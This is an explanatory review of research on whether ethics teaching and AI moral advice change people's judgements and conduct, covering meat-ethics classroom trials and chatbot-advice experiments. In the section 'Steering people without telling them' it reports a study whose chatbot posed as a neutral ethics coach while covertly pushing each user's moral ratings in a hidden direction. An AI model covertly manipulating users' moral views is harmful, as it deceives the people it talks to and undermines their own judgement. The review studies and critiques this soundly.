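Schwitzgebel had good reason to expect that ethics classes would not change behaviour. He and Joshua Rust had found that ethics professors behaved no better than other professors on measures such as giving to charity, answering students' emails, stealing library books and keeping in touch with their mothers. In the same line of research, philosophers were much more likely than other professors to say eating meat was wrong, but reported eating about as much of it.

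Peter Singer, the philosopher best known for arguing against eating meat, and Bradford Cokelet both expected a class on the subject to influence students. They tested this with Eric Schwitzgebel. They chose meat because students' opinions on it seemed likely to be changeable, and because philosophers who write about it mostly agree that people should eat less factory-farmed meat, so any effect of a good class should be in that direction. Meat eating is also easier to measure than kindness.

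The trial involved 1,332 students in four introductory philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside, in 2017. About half the students spent one week on the ethics of eating meat. They read a ten-page article by James Rachels, who argues that our enjoyment of meat doesn't justify the suffering involved in producing it, and then discussed it for 50 minutes in small groups. They could also watch an 11-minute video with footage from factory farms. The rest read an article by Singer about giving to charity instead of buying luxuries, and had their own discussion and optional video. After exclusions, mostly of students who had missed the discussion, 1,143 remained.

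About a week later, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. The difference could have come from politeness towards the teacher, even though the questionnaire was anonymous. So the researchers also obtained records of 13,642 campus food purchases by the 495 students who had paid with their student cards at restaurants with itemised receipts. The students did not know that anyone would look at these records.

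The main results cover purchases of at least $4.99, which excludes most snacks and drinks. The share of these purchases containing meat fell from 52% before the class to 45% afterwards in the meat group, and stayed at 52% in the charity group. If the class had made no difference, the two groups would have diverged this much by chance about 2% of the time. With snacks and drinks included, the share fell from 28% to 25% in the meat group and barely changed in the charity group.

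Hardly any of the students gave up meat. The researchers checked the receipts of students who had bought little meat after the class and found only two clear vegetarians, one of whom had been buying meat before the class. The drop came from many students eating somewhat less meat.

It is unclear what changed their behaviour. Students who thought that eating meat was unethical bought only slightly less of it (a correlation of −0.13). Even stated plans to choose other food correlated only weakly with meat purchases (−0.22). Rachels's argument may have persuaded some students, while others may have felt disgusted by the video or noticed that their classmates were cutting down. All the teaching assistants who led the meat discussions were vegetarians, and some told their students so.

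The trial has other weaknesses. Random assignment was only approximate, and more haphazard in the autumn than in the spring. Only nine teaching assistants taught the meat classes, and everyone in a class shared the same discussion, but the statistical models treated the students as independent. This probably makes the result look more certain than it is. The researchers could not preregister their analysis of the receipts, because they hadn't expected to get them.

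The researchers had originally planned to measure food choices with $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant, but this test found no difference between the groups. Students redeemed only a third of the vouchers, and 10% of those in each group bought a meal without meat. The confidence interval extended about 6 percentage points in either direction, so the voucher test could easily have missed most of the effect seen in the receipts.

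The charity class may have backfired. Students who had read Singer's case against luxuries were less likely to say they planned to avoid spending on them than students who had read about meat (d = 0.25). They may have resented the argument or realised how demanding it was. A similar class on a different subject gave a very different result, so the success with meat may not carry over to other moral questions.

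### Repeating the class with and without a film

The same team ran a second study in autumn 2019, reported in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023). This time all 730 students in the analysis studied meat ethics, and about half watched the factory-farm film in class. Most of the teaching assistants ate meat. The researchers compared the participants with 226 students who were not in the three courses but had ID numbers next to those of participants. They preregistered the main analysis.

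The table shows the share of purchases of at least $4.99 that contained meat in both studies.

| Group | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2017, meat class | 52% | 45% |
| 2017, charity class | 52% | 52% |
| 2019, meat class with film | 51% | 37% |
| 2019, meat class without film | 50% | 47% |
| 2019, students outside the courses | 52% | 53% |

In the film and non-film classes combined, the share fell from 51% to 42%. The decline was about as large among students with meat-eating teaching assistants as among those with vegetarian ones, so the earlier result probably didn't depend on vegetarian teachers.

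The film's contribution is less clear. It made no detectable difference to opinions, and overall agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%. Purchases fell further among students who saw the film, as you would expect if emotional involvement affects conduct more than opinion. But the researchers had receipts for only 113 participants, about half of whom had seen it. Among students who did not see the film, the drop in larger purchases could easily be chance, although a drop across all purchases, from 30% to 25%, just reached statistical significance.

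At the end of each class, students could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. The teaching assistant left the room, and anyone who wanted to pledge drew a doodle on a sheet. Overall, 39% of students pledged, but the share ranged from 5% in one class to 79% in another. The quality of the arguments presumably didn't vary that much between classes, so students probably influenced each other a good deal. In one class, a student stood up and announced that they would pledge, which seemed to encourage others.

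Most of those who pledged later said they had kept their pledge, though their receipts can't confirm this. The receipts do show that 17% of subsequent purchases contained meat among students who said they would largely avoid factory-farmed meat for the next month, compared with 26% among the other students.

### How long the effect lasts

In the 2017 trial, the effect did not appear to fade over several weeks. The meat share was 47% in the first two weeks after the class and 45% over the whole period. The team had hoped to follow students for a year or more after the second study, but the pandemic prevented it.

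A trial at Occidental College in Los Angeles lasted longer. In *Environmental Awareness and Consumer Behavior*, Jalil, Tasoff and Vargas-Bustamante (2017) registered a plan to randomly assign whole courses to hear or not hear a 50-minute talk on meat and climate change, and then track the students' cafeteria purchases. The talk also covered the health benefits of eating less meat, so it wasn't purely about ethics.

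Schwitzgebel and colleagues summarise the first year's results, which cover 215 students in ten economics classes and 49,289 lunches and dinners. Among students who heard the talk, the share of purchases with meat fell from about 58% to 54%, then slowly returned to about its starting level. In the control group, it stayed between 65% and 67%. The groups differed before the talk, which can easily happen when researchers randomly assign ten classes rather than hundreds of individuals.

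The trial's abstract, reproduced in The Vegan Society's *Eating to Save the Planet*, gives a more optimistic account, reporting that the effect was strongest in the first semester but remained statistically significant throughout the academic year. Both accounts could be true if the control group's meat share rose gradually while the other group's returned to its starting point.

A later follow-up found a much longer effect. *Students ate less meat in the three years after hearing talk* (2023) reports that those students ate 9% less meat on average over the next three years. *Educational Presentations Reduce Meat Consumption Across Two Universities* (Hankins, Balhatchet and colleagues, 2025) gives the reduction as 5.6 percentage points. The two figures agree if about 62% of meals contained meat before the talk.

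An effect that lasts three years is remarkable for a 50-minute session. Students eat several times a day, so a small change could become a habit, and friends who eat together could help each other keep to it. But the trial had so few classes that a few groups of friends whose diets changed for some other reason could also have affected the result. The result would be easier to trust if another college repeated the trial.

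### Documentaries that changed only intentions

Mathur, Peacock and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of a Theory-Informed Documentary to Reduce Consumption of Meat*, tested a 20-minute film made by The Humane League, an animal-welfare charity. The film covers health, the environment and animal suffering. It shows footage from factory farms and slaughterhouses, and it cuts from live chickens to packaged chicken in a supermarket. It also tells viewers that plant-based eating is becoming more popular.

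In the first of three experiments, 649 people in the US watched either this film or a motivational talk about vulnerability. Twelve days later, the researchers invited them to what looked like an unrelated survey about food, to discourage them from giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Only 3% of those who had seen the film seemed to guess the survey's purpose. The film group reported eating only a third of an ounce less meat, eggs and dairy per week than the control group, with a confidence interval from 6.1 ounces less to 5.5 ounces more.

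For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 300 similar people and asked about their intentions as soon as the video ended. Of those who watched the film, 68% intended to eat less meat and other animal products, compared with 20% of the control group. On the full scale of answers, intentions shifted by d = 0.65, almost exactly the average shift in the experiments that Webb and Sheeran pooled. Behaviour changed by 0.36 in those pooled experiments and by 0.01 in Mathur and colleagues' first experiment.

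People may have meant what they said but not followed through, or they may have been polite. To check, the researchers asked people in the second experiment what they had eaten in the week *before* the film. The film couldn't have changed that, so any difference between viewers and others would suggest that viewers were adjusting their answers. Viewers reported eating about 4 ounces less, but a gap of that size could easily be chance.

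The third experiment combined the film with pledges and a reminder. Its 665 participants came from a Stanford register of people interested in nutrition research. Those who saw the film could then pledge to cut down on particular foods. Those who pledged chose a strategy and a target date, and later received an email reminder. Of the people who saw the film, 60% made at least one pledge. Two weeks later, the film group reported eating 2.5 ounces less per week than the control group, a difference again well within the range of chance. Only a third of participants answered the final survey, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

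These results conflict with the classroom trials less than they seem to. A fall from 52% to 45% of purchases is equivalent to a d of roughly 0.14, and the first documentary experiment could not rule out an effect of that size. The comparison is rough, because one trial counted purchases and the other relied on people's memory of how much they had eaten, which is noisy enough that a small effect would be easy to miss. The classes also included things the film didn't, such as a discussion with people the students would see again the following week.

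Hankins and colleagues found that videos changed behaviour in two small UK trials that observed real meals. In Edinburgh, participants watched a video of about 40 minutes, either on the environmental impact of meat or, in the control group, on renewable energy, and received a voucher for a local café. Of the 22 people in the meat group whose vouchers counted, 16 chose a vegetarian or vegan meal, compared with 5 of 17 in the control group. The difference is large, but it would not have been statistically significant if just two of those 16 had chosen differently.

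The other trial offered 102 Cambridge students a free formal dinner. About 20% of those who had watched a video about meat chose the plant-based menu, and nobody in the control group did. Each trial measured only one meal, and people may behave differently when the meal is a reward for having just watched a video about sustainability.

*Meaningfully reducing meat consumption is an unsolved problem* summarises a meta-analysis by Seth Ariel Green, Benny Smith and Maya Mathur of the most rigorous randomised trials. They concluded that no message or method is yet a well-validated way to get people to eat less meat and other animal products. Across 41 studies, the average effect was small but probably not zero (d = 0.07), roughly equivalent to a fall from 52% to 49% of purchases. *Can we do useful meta-analysis?* (2025), a post about two outside evaluations of the meta-analysis, describes it as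 ambitious and useful but with important limitations.

You can tell little from an average over leaflets, films and classes about how well the best of them work, and few trials have measured what people actually ate. According to *Changing Hearts and Plates*, a report on a trial of animal-welfare pamphlets, only three earlier randomised trials had real data on meat consumption in everyday settings. Two of them, at Riverside and Occidental, tested education.

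### Financial advisers, office staff and police officers

Students have little to lose by acting on an argument when they choose lunch. Doing the right thing at work can cost people money or make them unpopular, but employers keep records that researchers can use.

*Can Ethics Be Taught?* (Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter, 2020) studied US investment advisers. One of their qualifying exams had been changed to cover less material on rules and ethics, so advisers who passed the earlier version had to study more of both. These advisers were about a quarter less likely to commit misconduct. They were also more likely to leave firms where a scandal had broken out, which suggests that they had learned more than a list of rules.

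This is one of the few studies to link ethics teaching to serious wrongdoing over people's careers. But it isn't a randomised trial, and advisers who qualified at different times may differ in other ways. The records also leave out misconduct that nobody noticed. Someone who must pass an exam to get a job has a stronger reason to study than a student in an optional seminar.

Diversity training has a less encouraging record. In *The mixed effects of online diversity training* (2019), Chang, Milkman and colleagues randomly assigned 3,016 employees of a global company to an online course about bias or to a placebo course, then tracked workplace decisions for up to 20 weeks. The training improved attitudes but not behaviour among groups of employees who had been relatively less supportive of women. It changed some behaviour among groups who were already strongly supportive.

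This resembles the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which most signatures came from existing supporters. An employer's ethics course may therefore improve conduct least among the people it was meant to reach.

Dube, MacArthur and Shah (2025), in *A Cognitive View of Policing*, had more success training Chicago police officers. They thought that some needless force and arrests happen because officers under pressure settle too quickly on one reading of a situation. For example, a man who ignores a shouted order may be defiant or deaf. The training taught officers to consider such alternatives before acting.

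The researchers randomly assigned 2,070 police officers to receive the training or not. In later tests, trained officers considered more evidence and came up with more explanations for people's behaviour. On the street, they used less force and made fewer discretionary arrests and fewer arrests of Black people, though they were no less active than other officers. They were also injured less often.

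The course taught a habit of thought instead of arguing about right and wrong, so it arguably wasn't ethics training. People who avoid a needless arrest benefit either way, but the difference limits what we can infer from the trial about ordinary ethics courses. Most of those don't have participants practise a specific decision or check whether they later make it differently.

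## Experiments on whether AI advice changes moral judgements

Before ChatGPT existed, researchers were already testing whether moral advice from AI influences people, and they tested ChatGPT's own advice within weeks of its release. They can randomly assign people to AI advice more easily than to ethics courses, because a chat takes minutes and people can have it at home. The experiments show that advice changes people's answers, but it is less clear how long the change lasts or whether it carries over to cases the advice did not cover.

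Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) describe an early experiment in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*. In December 2022 they asked ChatGPT, in various wordings, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and it sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against. They then showed one of these answers to people facing a trolley problem. In the "switch" version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you divert it to a track where it will kill one. In the "bridge" version, you can stop it only by pushing a large stranger off a bridge onto the track.

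People who read an argument for the sacrifice approved of it more often than people who read one against it. In the bridge version, the advice determined which side the majority took. Yet 80% of participants said they would have given the same answer without advice.

Krügel and colleagues checked this claim by working out how each participant said they would have answered without advice. Because the advice was assigned at random, these answers should have been about the same in every group. Instead, they still leaned towards the advice people had read, so many participants must have been wrong about themselves. Fewer participants, 67%, thought that the others would have given the same answers without advice.

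The experiment has two limitations. First, the analysis covers only the 767 of 1,851 recruits who could correctly identify both their adviser and its advice. The researchers had preregistered this rule, but people who remember the advice are probably those who paid attention to it, so the effect on a typical reader may be smaller. Second, because everyone received advice, the experiment shows how far apart the two kinds of advice left people, but not how far either kind moved them from the view they would have held without it.

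### Does it matter that the adviser is a machine?

Krügel and colleagues told some participants that the advice came from a human moral adviser, which made little difference. In *What Should (A)I Do?*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Regensburg, Wolff (2026) tested the same question in four studies. This time, at least the first two studies had control groups that got no advice.

The first study had 1,168 participants, mostly students. They faced up to nine dilemmas, and the advised groups read a few sentences recommending one of the options. ChatGPT wrote all the advice, but half of the advised participants saw it labelled as a human expert's. Rule-based advice, which puts moral rules ahead of good outcomes, raised the odds of a rule-based choice by 75% with the AI label and 78% with the human label. For a typical person and dilemma, Wolff's model implies that the probability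 of a rule-based choice rose from about 42% to 56%. Utilitarian advice had no detectable effect.

Wolff suggests that people more readily accept advice that fits common moral norms. That may be true, but the average includes choices such as taking a train or a bus, where calling one option rule-based means little.

The second study used everyday conflicts between helping yourself and helping someone else, and advice shifted choices in both directions. Its 754 participants chose the selfish option about 37% of the time without advice. Selfish advice raised this to just under half, whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human. Altruistic advice lowered it to about 31% with the AI label and 27% with the human one. The label made a difference only for altruistic advice about strangers, which participants were more likely to follow if they thought a human had given it.

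In the third study, 361 people saw AI-labelled and human-labelled advice side by side. They mostly followed the advice when the two advisers agreed. When the advisers disagreed, people went by what each one recommended and how helpful it seemed, and showed no general preference for the human-labelled advice.

In both Wolff's and Krügel and colleagues' experiments, a machine wrote the advice that was labelled as human. The experiments therefore measured the effect of the label and didn't test whether ChatGPT argues as well as a person would. The results suggest that telling users they are talking to an AI won't protect them much from bad advice.

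### Changing an answer already given

People often ask for advice when they have already partly decided. In Wolff's fourth study, participants made a decision before receiving advice, and they were much less likely to stick to that decision if the advice opposed it.

In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) asked 56 younger and 74 older adults about the switch and bridge versions of the trolley problem, then showed them ChatGPT's arguments against their answers. Afterwards, 32% changed their answer to the switch version and 37% changed their answer to the bridge version. People who had been less confident or had found the question harder were more likely to change their answers, but general trust in AI and experience with chatbots didn't predict who would. In the bridge version, older people who did worse on cognitive tests were especially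 likely to change their answers.

Some of these people might have changed sides anyway. Tamura and colleagues had no group that answered twice without seeing a counterargument. Their six-point scale also had no midpoint, so a hesitant person who moved from 3 to 4 counted as having reversed their judgement.

In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) gave 62 US military cadets advice in one direction and then in the opposite direction. The cadets had spent three months working with an assistant in simulated military operations. The assistant was a robot for 41 of them and a human for the other 21.

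The cadets then considered a war in which they had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians'. Their five options ranged from saving all the civilians and losing all the soldiers, with about 6 million deaths, to the reverse, with about 4 million. After the cadets gave a first answer, their assistant advised them in writing to minimise total deaths, and 30 of the 62 changed their answer. The assistant then advised minimising civilian deaths instead, and 28 of those 30 changed again. Sixteen of the 30 returned to their first answer. The robot and the human had about the same influence.

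The experiment had no comparison group without advice, but random wavering can't explain the pattern, because every cadet who changed their answer after the second piece of advice moved in the recommended direction. The reason they moved is less clear. Most cadets had initially leaned towards protecting civilians, and the advice to do so always came second. Some may have been following their assistant again. Others may have welcomed an excuse to return to their own view, and one wrote of the final choice, "This was my original answer."

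Nearly half of the 30 gave a final answer that differed from their first. Tossell and colleagues call this a lasting change, but "lasting" is too strong because all three answers were part of the same task. The cadets' explanations are more informative. Few said that they were simply obeying, and many gave the kind of reason that their assistant's latest advice had emphasised. Mentions of minimising deaths fell after the second piece of advice, while mentions of protecting civilians rose. Either the advice changed which considerations the cadets thought important, or it just gave them a reason to write down.

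### Two chatbots with opposite principles

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can change how people approach moral questions in general, which is more worrying than a change of mind about one trolley problem. They built two chatbots on GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI. One argued from moral rules, such as the rule against killing, and the other argued for whatever would produce the best overall result.

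A person's general approach to moral dilemmas is hard to measure because different motives can lead to the same answer. If you refuse to push the stranger off the bridge, you may care a lot about the rule against killing, or you may just not care much about the five people on the track. Process dissociation, a method from memory research that Conway and Gawronski applied to moral dilemmas in 2013, separates these two possibilities by comparing answers to two sets of dilemmas.

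Lyu and colleagues used ten dilemmas of each kind. In the conflict dilemmas, a harmful act would do more good than harm, so rules and consequences point in different directions. In the no-conflict dilemmas, a similar act would achieve too little to be worth it, so both are reasons to refuse. An example would be killing one person to save five others from a mild illness. The calculation then has three steps:

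1. Work out the share of harmful acts that a person rejects in the no-conflict dilemmas (N) and in the conflict dilemmas (C).
2. Subtract to get the utilitarian score: U = N − C. Someone who cares about consequences will reject harm more often when it achieves little.
3. Divide to get the rule-based score: R = C / (1 − U). The method assumes that consequences settle a share U of the answers and that the rule against harm can only affect the rest. In the conflict dilemmas, consequences favour the harmful act, so every rejection must come from the rule.

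Here are two imaginary people:

| | Rejects harm, no conflict | Rejects harm, conflict | Utilitarian score | Rule-based score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carla | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.30 | 0.86 |
| David | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0 | 0.60 |

An ordinary trolley study would treat them as the same, because they reject equally many harmful acts in the conflict dilemmas. But Carla is more concerned than David about both rules and consequences, and the two concerns partly cancel out. (The method breaks down for a perfect utilitarian, whose U of 1 would mean dividing by zero. Lyu and colleagues had to exclude five such people across their two studies.)

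In the first study, 124 people answered all 20 dilemmas on their own. A week later, they discussed each one with a chatbot and answered again. They exchanged about 2.5 rounds of messages per dilemma, or nearly 50 per person. Two weeks after that, they answered the dilemmas again without help. The table gives average scores on a standardised scale, where 0 is the average across the whole study and each unit is one standard deviation.

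| Chatbot | Score | Before | After the chats | Two weeks later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule-based | Rule-based | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Rule-based | Utilitarian | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarian | Rule-based | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Utilitarian | Utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each chatbot raised the score that matched its own principles and left the other roughly unchanged. Right after the chats, the two groups differed by a d of 0.90 on the rule-based score and 0.98 on the utilitarian score. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. A random person who had talked to the rule-based chatbot would have a higher rule-based score than a random person from the other group about 74% of the time right after the chats, and about 65% of the time two weeks later.

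Only the rule-based shift faded by a statistically significant amount, so Lyu and colleagues conclude that the utilitarian shift was more durable. But the scores fell by 0.16 and 0.23, a difference too small to support much of a conclusion.

### Did people adopt the principles?

Lyu and colleagues say the two-week result suggests "deep internalization rather than superficial agreement". If participants had only been humouring the chatbot, they would presumably have gone back to their old answers afterwards.

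A third possibility is that people remembered the dilemmas. The retest used the same 20 that they had discussed with the chatbot, so someone who had become convinced that a particular act was wrong could give the same answer two weeks later without applying any principle. Lyu and colleagues chose a two-week gap partly to let memories fade, but people probably remember a case better after arguing about it. New dilemmas would have been a better test, because if people had adopted a principle, their answers to cases they had never discussed should have shifted too.

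The first study also had no group without a chatbot, so it's unclear how much of the lasting difference between the groups came from each chatbot. Answering the same questions three times could change anyone's scores, but it would do so in both groups and therefore can't explain why their scores diverged.

A second study, with 274 people in the US, included a control group that answered the dilemmas alone. Compared with this group, people who talked to the rule-based chatbot had higher rule-based scores (d = 0.77), and people who talked to the utilitarian chatbot had higher utilitarian scores (d = 0.67). The rule-based chatbot also lowered utilitarian scores (d = −0.75), which it hadn't clearly done in the first study. The second study didn't retest participants later, so neither study followed a control group over time.

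The second study did ask people about issues the chatbots had not been set up to discuss. After the dilemmas, participants rated 11 policies that their local government might introduce, including abortion rights, compulsory vaccination, a ban on most private gun ownership, and the torture of terrorists. Lyu and colleagues report that the rule-based chatbot, by raising people's rule-based scores, lowered their support for ten of the policies and their willingness to vote for all 11. On the seven-point agreement scale, the estimated effects ranged from about 0.2 points for quarantine enforcement to 0.5 for abortion rights. The utilitarian chatbot had no such effect on any policy.

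These figures come from a mediation analysis, not a simple comparison of the groups. The analysis estimates how much the chatbot raised the rule-based score and how much that score predicts opposition to a policy, then multiplies the two. The experiment randomised which chatbot people talked to, but not their rule-based scores. People with high scores may oppose these policies for other reasons, such as their religion or a general dislike of government.

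It is also odd that one moral outlook would turn people against both abortion rights and the death penalty, and against both gun restrictions and surveillance. Lyu and colleagues' explanation is that people who worry about breaking moral rules prefer to leave things as they are. Another possibility is that people simply got used to saying no. The rule-based score comes entirely from rejecting proposed acts, and hearing a chatbot argue against proposals in 20 conversations may make people more inclined to reject the next 11. Including some policies that repeal existing rules, or asking whether people would object to leaving things unchanged, would help to tell these explanations apart.

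### Steering people without telling them

Whereas Lyu and colleagues' chatbots argued for the same principles with everyone, Teng and colleagues' chatbot pushed each person in a direction that depended on their first answer. Their 53 participants, recruited at the University of Hong Kong, rated how immoral eight acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. In one, a manager promotes a relative who does her job badly. After rating each act, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. They discussed the act in four of the rounds and a neutral topic, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs, in the other four.

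The chatbot tried to lower first ratings above 5 and raise those below 5. Its instructions described it as a neutral "ethics dialogue coach" and barred it from revealing which way it was pushing. It was supposed to bring up considerations through questions and comparisons, without judging the user, so it would have looked to participants much like a Socratic adviser.

Among the 26 people who initially rated some acts low and had complete data, the average rating for those acts rose from 3.19 to 4.44 after the chat and was 4.67 two weeks later. Ratings that were initially high fell after the chat and were lower still two weeks later. Teng and colleagues conclude that the effect lasted and grew.

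Regression to the mean could produce the same pattern. Suppose your settled view of the manager is a 5.5, but your rating on any given day may be a point higher or lower. If you give a 6.5, the chatbot argues for a lower rating, but your next rating will probably be lower anyway. The reverse happens if you give a 4.5. Because the chatbot always pushes in the direction ratings tend to drift by themselves, even a chatbot that had no effect would seem persuasive when you rated the manager again later.

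The main control comparison doesn't solve this problem. The average rating in the neutral rounds stayed close to 5.5 because high ratings drifting down cancelled out low ratings drifting up. Teng and colleagues therefore split the control ratings, comparing the high ones with ratings the chatbot had tried to lower and the low ones with ratings it had tried to raise.

The immediate effect passes this check, though only narrowly for high ratings (p = 0.045). Ratings changed over the five minutes when the chatbot argued about the act, but not when it talked about something else. This is reassuring, although people can easily remember a number they gave five minutes earlier, so their ratings were unlikely to drift much anyway.

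The two-week effect is less clear. Between the end of the session and the follow-up, high ratings in the control group fell significantly without any persuasion, while those that the chatbot had already lowered did not fall significantly further. Teng and colleagues treat this as evidence that the persuasion lasted, but it also means that the gap between the control and persuaded ratings was narrowing. The published check doesn't test whether persuaded ratings fell more than high control ratings between the *first* rating and the follow-up, which is the relevant comparison. Low ratings in the control group also seemed to drift upwards, and their change after the session did not differ significantly from that in the persuaded group.

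Whether the effect grew also depends on how you calculate its size. Teng and colleagues report that d for the stricter judgements rose from 1.58 after the chat to over 2 at follow-up. If you instead divide the change in the average rating by the standard deviation of the ratings, d is about 0.95 both times.

Teng and colleagues also infer that participants didn't notice the steering, because they found the persuasive chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the neutral one. This is weak evidence. People can like someone they know is trying to change their mind, and it is unclear what "convincing" means in a chat about cats and dogs. It would have been more informative to ask participants afterwards what they thought the chatbot had been trying to do.

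### Why a changed answer is not a changed act

The strongest evidence that AI advice changes moral judgements comes from experiments that randomly assigned people to receive one of two opposing pieces of advice. Depending on the advice, people moved towards rules or consequences, and towards selfishness or altruism. At least some of them must have moved in the wrong direction, so the change can't be a general improvement in their moral thinking.

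None of these experiments shows whether advice changes what people do, because participants had no chance to act on it. The "decisions" in Wolff's study were selections on a screen, and the voting question in Lyu and colleagues' study was about an imaginary local government. Participants lost nothing by changing an answer, as with the slider in the laptop dilemma.

Trolley problems make it especially hard to study whether advice changes behaviour as well as judgements, because people rarely face such situations. Wolff's everyday dilemmas are more promising, because people do face conflicts between their own interests and someone else's, and researchers can observe some of their choices, such as whether to give away money.

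## Experiments on whether people weigh the machine's reasons or defer

When people change their answer after reading a chatbot's advice, they may have weighed its reasons or simply deferred to it. The new answer looks the same either way, so researchers have to alter the advice and see whether it still persuades. Landes, Francis and Everett did this in three studies of everyday dilemmas, including the one about the laptop. They concluded that people defer to an AI's moral advice as long as it seems good enough, but their results also fit some less worrying explanations.

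### The same advice from a chatbot and a philosopher

In Study 1, 189 participants in the UK considered six dilemmas, such as whether to miss a birthday party because your favourite band is playing, and read four sentences of advice about each. Some participants got only altruistic advice and others only selfish advice. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but the researchers told about half of the participants that it came from "Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy".

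On the 100-point scale, people who read selfish advice answered 13 to 15 points more selfishly than people who read altruistic advice. The gap was about the same whether the advice was labelled as coming from a philosopher or a chatbot. Yet participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than the chatbot (58 out of 100 against 51), and as more trustworthy when the advice was altruistic.

If people relied on the adviser's authority, the more trusted adviser should persuade them more, but only slightly more if the difference in trust is small. If persuasion were proportional to the reliability ratings, a gap of 14 points with the philosopher's name on the advice would shrink to about 12 with the chatbot's. The study was far too small to detect that difference. Going by the published figures, it could have missed a difference of 10 points between the two gaps. Larger experiments by Krügel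 and colleagues and by Wolff also found that the label matters little, so a big difference is unlikely.

### An adviser that had just talked nonsense

Study 2 tested whether people still listen to an adviser with a bad record. Its 490 participants first answered either the laptop dilemma or one about a used car. They then tried "AdviceAI", which the researchers described as an experimental system that needed feedback. It was really GPT-4o, with hidden instructions to give some people useful advice and others advice that only looked useful.

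Participants asked AdviceAI two questions of their own and read its advice on another dilemma. When one person asked what to do about teammates who weren't doing their share of the work, AdviceAI suggested choosing an anthem for the project, doing interpretive dance every day and keeping at least three varieties of potted plant.

Participants then returned to the original dilemma. This time they read a sensible argument attributed to AdviceAI, but actually taken from one of the passages in Study 1, and answered again. The table shows the average change in their answers, as implied by the study's statistical model. A plus sign means answers became more altruistic.

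| Final advice | After useful answers | After nonsense |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Altruistic | +6 | +11 |
| Selfish | −18 | −18 |

Participants had noticed the nonsense. Before the final advice, they rated the bad adviser's quality at −33 on a scale from −50 to 50, and the good one's at 38. Afterwards they still said they would be less willing to follow the bad adviser, but it had persuaded them just as well. Its altruistic and selfish advice pushed people 29 points apart, compared with 24 points for the good adviser. These data are hard to reconcile with a true advantage of more than about 5 points for the good adviser.

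This looks reassuring. Anna, who keeps her promise only because the chatbot told her to, should stop listening once she learns that it gives terrible advice. The participants kept listening, so they were apparently responding to the passage itself rather than to the adviser's reputation.

However, the passage also raised participants' rating of the bad adviser from −33 to about 1, so some may have decided that the adviser had improved. Landes and colleagues also suggest that people may treat sensible-looking text as a sign that the advice is safe to follow, without thinking through what the text says about the uncle. Psychologists call this kind of sign a peripheral cue. To test whether the reasons themselves made a difference, the researchers had to remove them.

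### Good reasons, no reasons and absurd reasons

The 663 participants in Study 3 all used the useful version of AdviceAI, which then recommended the selfish option in the final dilemma. It defended the recommendation in one of three ways. For the laptop, they were roughly these:

| Version | What AdviceAI told participants |
| --- | --- |
| Good reasons | Sell it online. You could spend the extra $100 on your education or future upgrades, and your uncle will probably understand. |
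| No reasons | Sell it for more money. (A neutral retelling of the two offers followed, to make the text as long as the others.) |
| Absurd reasons | Sell it online. Laptops can become sentient and may feel underappreciated at $200, and fortune-telling squirrels predict that you will become a legend among electronics. |

People who saw no reasons for AdviceAI's recommendation became 7 points more selfish. The published averages imply a shift of about 10 points for people who saw good reasons, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. People who saw absurd reasons became 7 points more altruistic, contrary to the recommendation. The researchers had not predicted this reversal in their preregistration and advise caution about it.

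Landes and colleagues explain the results with a rule of thumb, "seems good enough". On this account, people glance at the advice for signs that something is wrong and adopt the recommendation if they find none. Landes and colleagues compare this to using AI to write code or a tricky email, where you might check that the output isn't obviously broken and then try it. They think people do this to save mental effort, and Wolff likewise concludes that people use moral advice as a shortcut.

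Landes and colleagues count this as deference, though of an unusual kind. People defer to a doctor because the doctor has a good record. The participants in Study 2 paid little attention to AdviceAI's record, so if they were deferring, they would have deferred to almost anyone who wrote a plausible paragraph. Philosophers who object to moral deference would find this even harder to defend than deference to an adviser with a good record.

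Most participants, however, reported that AdviceAI had not affected their answer, and they tended to deny that its recommendation was itself a reason to change it. Those who saw good reasons were more likely to say that the advice had made them rethink, but their answers had not shifted detectably more than those of participants who saw none. Self-reports therefore seem to be a poor measure of how advice influences people.

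### The same result with a trolley problem

A second team independently reached a similar result. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, a preprint later published as *Justification optional*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) gave 1,269 people the dilemma about pushing a stranger off a bridge. Participants saw what looked like an answer from ChatGPT, either for or against the sacrifice. Some saw only a recommendation, and others also saw a short argument for it. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from a human moral adviser instead.

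People accepted advice with an argument no more readily than advice without one, whether the adviser was an AI or a human. Unlike Study 3, the experiment had no conversation beforehand and no filler text to equalise the length of the advice, but it usefully complements that study because it tested advice in both directions.

Krügel and colleagues suggest that advice offers people a "cheap way" out of a dilemma, although the published version says only that it "might" do so. If you can't decide between letting five people die and pushing someone to his death, a definite answer brings some relief, even if it comes without an argument and from an adviser you don't much trust.

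This explanation predicts that advice will most influence people who feel torn. Tamura and colleagues' less confident participants were more likely to change their answers. But people who carefully weigh reasons would show the same pattern, because an argument is more likely to sway someone who is undecided.

### Other explanations for the missing effect of reasons

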